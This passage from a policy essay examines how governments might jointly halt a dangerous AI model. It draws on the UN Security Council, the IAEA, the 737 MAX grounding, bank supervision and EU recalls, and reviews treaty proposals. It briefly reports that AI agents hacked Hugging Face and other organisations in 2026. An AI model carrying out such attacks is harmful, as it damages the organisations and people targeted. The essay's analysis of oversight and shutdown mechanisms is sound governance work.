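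Such a resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain) can block it. The Charter requires a country to abstain when the Council recommends how to settle a dispute to which that country is a party, but not when the Council orders measures under Article 41. The United States or China could therefore veto an order against a model from its own country.

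Even a unanimous Security Council would depend on national governments to carry out a shutdown, because its orders bind states, not companies. The UN Participation Act of 1945 lets the US president carry out such an order by cutting communications and trade with foreign countries or their nationals. Like export controls, this power covers dealings with foreigners, so it might not stop Americans from using an American model at home.

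The Council would be most useful if the home country wanted a halt but could not reach every copy. China could not make the Brazilian telecoms company in the earlier example delete its copy, but a Council resolution could require Brazil to order the deletion. If the United States and China both feared an open-weight model, a resolution could require every country to order its cloud companies to delete it, though people with private copies could still hide them.

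The Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI on 23 September 2026. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned of a danger that no country could contain alone, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Kratsios replied that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports. China called for shared governance and does not oppose oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). China risks little by taking this position while the United States is certain to refuse, so it is hard to know what Beijing would accept in a treaty.

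### Why the nuclear agency is a poor model for a shutdown

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) with the power to inspect superintelligent systems and restrict their deployment. Many others have made the same comparison. The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities, but it cannot close a reactor.

IAEA inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. If they find a breach, they report it to the director general, who passes the report to the board of governors. The board can call on the country to remedy the breach and must report it to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. It can also ask for the return of material or equipment that the agency supplied. The agency's member states can suspend the country's membership rights by a two-thirds vote if the board recommends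 it. Only the Security Council can order the country to stop, and any of its five permanent members can veto that order.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006. The Council demanded in July that Iran stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions in December, but Iran kept enriching. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002.

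The IAEA has even less power over accidents. It publishes safety standards and sends experts to countries that invite them, but national regulators license the reactors. Under the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, a country that cannot make an existing plant safe should plan to shut it down "as soon as practically possible". The country itself judges whether the plant is unsafe, and it may consider its energy needs when it sets the date.

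Foreign governments have nonetheless persuaded countries to close dangerous reactors by offering something in return. In 1995, Ukraine agreed with the G7 and the European Commission to close Chernobyl in exchange for financial help, and the last reactor there stopped in December 2000. Lithuania shut its two Chernobyl-type reactors, in 2004 and 2009, as a condition of joining the EU. A country that hosts a dangerous AI model might respond to similar offers, such as access to chips or to a safer model, but the negotiations would take months at best.

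Nuclear inspections are a better precedent than the supposed power to order shutdowns. A brief from the United Nations (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising ways to verify what AI developers do, because they cannot build advanced models without it. Governments could track where chips go or redesign them to report or limit their own use. But unlike nuclear material, a model's weights can be copied in minutes by anyone with access to them. Counting chips would help show that a country had stopped a large training run, but it would be much weaker evidence that the country had stopped using a finished model, because running one takes far fewer chips.

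### How countries grounded the Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2019 national regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX almost everywhere within three days of a crash, although nobody had the power to ground it worldwide. The crash, in Ethiopia on 10 March, killed 157 people, and another in Indonesia less than five months earlier had killed 189. China grounded its airlines' 737 MAXs on 11 March. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU followed on 12 March, and the EU also barred foreign airlines from flying the plane in its airspace.

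The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the plane, said that evening that it had "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". It grounded the plane the next afternoon, a few hours after Canada did, citing new evidence from the crash site and satellite data.

These decisions were lawful because the 1944 Chicago Convention recognises each country's complete sovereignty over its airspace. The UN's aviation agency sets standards but gave no order. Countries also decided separately when the plane could return. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, European regulators did so in January 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with it in January 2023.

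Governments could withdraw an AI model in the same way, each using whatever domestic powers it has. A developer that lost China, Europe and a dozen other markets in two days would be under great pressure, and so would its home regulator. The evidence alone may have changed the FAA's mind, but by then the agency was also almost the only major regulator still defending the plane.

Withdrawing a model would protect a country much less than banning an aircraft does, though. An aircraft that may not enter a country's airspace cannot crash there, but if forty countries withdrew a model, people elsewhere could still use it to attack them. The developer might serve its remaining users faster, since it would have spare chips. Outsiders also often cannot tell whether a model was used in an attack, or which model it was, whereas everyone knew that two planes had crashed.

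### Home and host supervisors of banks

International banks have much the same structure as AI developers, with managers in one country and operations in many others. The supervisor in a bank's home country oversees the whole group, and supervisors in the other countries oversee its offices there.

Bank supervisors learned to coordinate partly because of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which operated in about 70 countries. Its parent company was in Luxembourg, one of its two main banks was in the Cayman Islands, and it ran much of its business from London. For years no supervisor saw enough of the group to understand how much of it was fraudulent. Once the Bank of England had clear evidence, it prepared a joint closure with a few other authorities, and on 5 July 1991 they seized BCCI's offices in several countries. A year later, the Basel Committee, a group of central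 banks and supervisors, agreed that one capable home authority should supervise each international bank as a whole. A host country that considers the home authority inadequate may restrict the bank's offices or refuse to let it open any.

After the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors set up a crisis group for each of the largest banks. Each group agrees in advance what information its members will share and what each will do if the bank fails. Neither the Basel Committee nor the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates much of this work, has legal power over a bank. National authorities make the decisions, often under laws they have changed to fit the common plan.

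This is the most useful of the comparisons for a served model. The home country and the main server countries could form a similar group for each leading developer. They would need to know where the copies are, which company can switch off each one, and whom to call at night. They could also draft their orders in advance and rehearse sending them together. The group could then stop the copies that cloud partners operate abroad without relying on the developer's contracts.

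Unlike a bank, however, an AI developer usually doesn't need a licence to open an office in a country. Many countries have no authority that could join such a group, and no licence to withdraw. Cooperation can also break down, as it has in banking. In October 2008, Britain used an anti-terrorism act to freeze the British assets of the failed Icelandic bank Landsbanki because it feared that Iceland would not compensate British savers. A server country whose hospitals depended on a model might act just as quickly to protect its own copy.

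### Recalls that spread from one country to another

In the EU, one country's decision about a product can spread to the others almost automatically. If French inspectors find that a toy can choke children, they report it through the EU's Safety Gate system, and inspectors elsewhere look for the toy in their own shops. For many products, Article 11 of the 2019 market-surveillance regulation also says that once one member state's authority has decided that a product breaks the rules, the others must presume that it does, unless one of them has investigated and concluded otherwise. Outside the EU, countries mostly just tell each other about recalls.

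A group of allied countries could adopt the same presumption for AI models. If Canada's safety institute found that a model would help almost anyone attack a water system, the other members would withdraw it unless their own tests showed that Canada was wrong. This would particularly help countries that cannot test advanced models themselves. Each government would still have the final say on its own territory, so it would give up less authority than it would to a world regulator.

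Officials in another country can check a finding about a toy by buying the same toy and testing it for a few euros. To check a finding about an AI model, they need access to the model, which may already be offline, and a description of the test, which might help attackers. According to Anthropic, in June 2026 the US government did not give details of the threat even to the developer. Other countries would be unwise to presume that such a finding was right. A workable agreement would need a secure way to share the evidence, and a rule that the presumption lapses if the country that made the finding does not share its evidence within a few days.

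### Proposals for something stronger

The boldest proposals would give an international body the power to halt AI development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews treaty proposals made since 2023 and puts forward its own. Under its proposal, developers that train a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to accept audits of the model, their security and their management. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The institutes already have a network, but governments would have to give it a very different job.

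Other designs begin with a coalition led by the United States and China, which would cap the size of training runs, track chips and restrict dangerous research. People could still use current models that are safe. Treaties like these are mainly meant to stop new models from being built, so a government that wanted to withdraw a model already on sale would need them to cover deployment as well.

Most governments that want a new body have asked for much less. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release. They also asked UN members to consider a body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).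 UN secretary-general António Guterres said on 23 November that he wanted a framework with independent oversight by next year (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). A body that convenes states could help them act together, but each state would still need its own power to stop a model.

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published by Chatham House, a London policy institute, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) expect little progress until something goes badly wrong. They argue that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on its own industry, and that China cannot let outsiders inspect its developers' weights and training. A crisis could briefly make governments willing to cooperate, so they want governments to prepare "off-the-shelf" treaties, agree which risks are unacceptable and decide what would trigger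 emergency powers. They also propose that AI safety institutes have a formal role in a crisis and that developers have shutdown procedures ready.

Chernobyl supports their argument. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and five months later countries adopted two conventions, one on giving early warning of nuclear accidents and one on helping each other afterwards. But the conventions committed governments only to share information and assistance, and gave no country the power to close another's reactors. Wilkinson and colleagues also accept that many crises change nothing, and they treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning.

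The summer of 2026 was a small test of their prediction. After AI agents hacked Hugging Face and other organisations, governments issued joint statements and the Security Council met. On 26 September, ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported that the two countries would set up a channel for handling AI incidents. They also promised further talks on AI's risks and benefits, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The incidents brought some cooperation but no new power to stop a model, though an attack that killed people might have produced more.

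Employees of the leading developers want preparations too. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026, they asked the US government to back international work on tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They worry that AI will speed up AI research while competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures within days, including those of Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, says the tools are meant for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, also stresses that the signatories did not ask for a slowdown now.

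The proposals differ most in how much they settle in advance.

| Proposal | Who would decide | On what evidence | A state that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* | A network of AI safety institutes | Audits of developers above a computing threshold | Incentives to join and comply |
| Call by 21 countries and the European Commission | Each state, after an international body convenes them | Agreed capability thresholds and the body's checks | No penalty among the main requests |
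| Wilkinson and colleagues | Governments, with safety institutes in a formal crisis role | Triggers and unacceptable risks agreed beforehand | May have other countries' rules imposed on it after a crisis |
| Employees' letter | Left open | Left open | Left open |

None of these proposals convincingly deals with a powerful state that refuses to comply. Other countries could deny it chips, but it could keep using the ones it has, and the United States controls much of the supply. Trade sanctions did not stop Iran from enriching uranium, and they would be far harder to use against either of the two largest economies.

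### Sovereignty and rivalry

The American objection to a world regulator has some merit. Most countries have no leading AI developer, so they could vote to halt an American model with little harm to their own industries, and some might do so to help a competitor catch up. The obvious safeguard is to require the home country's consent. But a home country that consents to a halt can usually order it alone, so the new body would add little beyond help with copies abroad. Without that safeguard, the United States and China would probably never join. No proposal that governments are considering solves this problem.

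Many user countries have the opposite interest. They already live with another government's decisions, as American allies found in June 2026, and an international body would give them a say. ICT4Peace (2026), a foundation that works on technology and peace, argues that governments exaggerate the conflict with sovereignty because they try to coordinate on AI as a whole. It would have them coordinate only at the narrow points where national systems collide, which it considers largely compatible with national control of data centres and cloud services. A model that attackers use across borders is a clear example of such a collision. A treaty would attract more signatures if it let each country decide other matters, such as what a chatbot may say about a president.

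Rival states can still reach some agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1987 to destroy a whole class of missiles, with inspectors on each other's territory. The United States and China would also need few partners, because they hold about 90 per cent of the computing power that the UN panel counted. Together they could halt most large training runs, but they could not by themselves stop people elsewhere from running a model whose weights had spread, because a small part of the remaining 10 per cent would be enough to run it.

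The new channel between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents could be a start. If an American model were attacking Chinese hospitals, Beijing could use the channel to share its evidence and ask Washington to halt the model. Washington could refuse, but it would at least have to decide quickly.

### Abuse and delay

When countries coordinate shutdowns, one country's mistake can spread to the others. Suppose ten countries agree that any one of them can trigger a halt in all ten, and each has a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm in a given year. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful halt is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. If a halt requires separate alarms from two countries, the chance falls to about 0.4 per cent. The real benefit would be smaller, since two countries might rely on the same faulty report. Requiring a second country would also make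 it harder for one government to use the system against a foreign competitor.

A second opinion takes time, and in an emergency that delay is the more serious objection. Governments spent about two years negotiating the Council of Europe's treaty, and even the Chernobyl conventions took five months. Open-weight models have recently caught up with the best closed ones in about two to seven months. If governments began negotiating only after a dangerous model appeared, anyone might be able to download an equally capable one by the time they finished.

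National regulators have moved much faster when they already had the power to act. They grounded the 737 MAX in three days, and they closed BCCI's main offices in one day after weeks of secret preparation. Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU could prepare the same way without waiting for a treaty or American approval. Each would first need a law that lets it order cloud companies to stop a model, and Britain's government declined to adopt one in September 2026. With those laws in place, the four could agree to halt a model for 72 hours when two of their safety institutes raised the alarm, and use that time to examine the evidence and press the model's home country to act.
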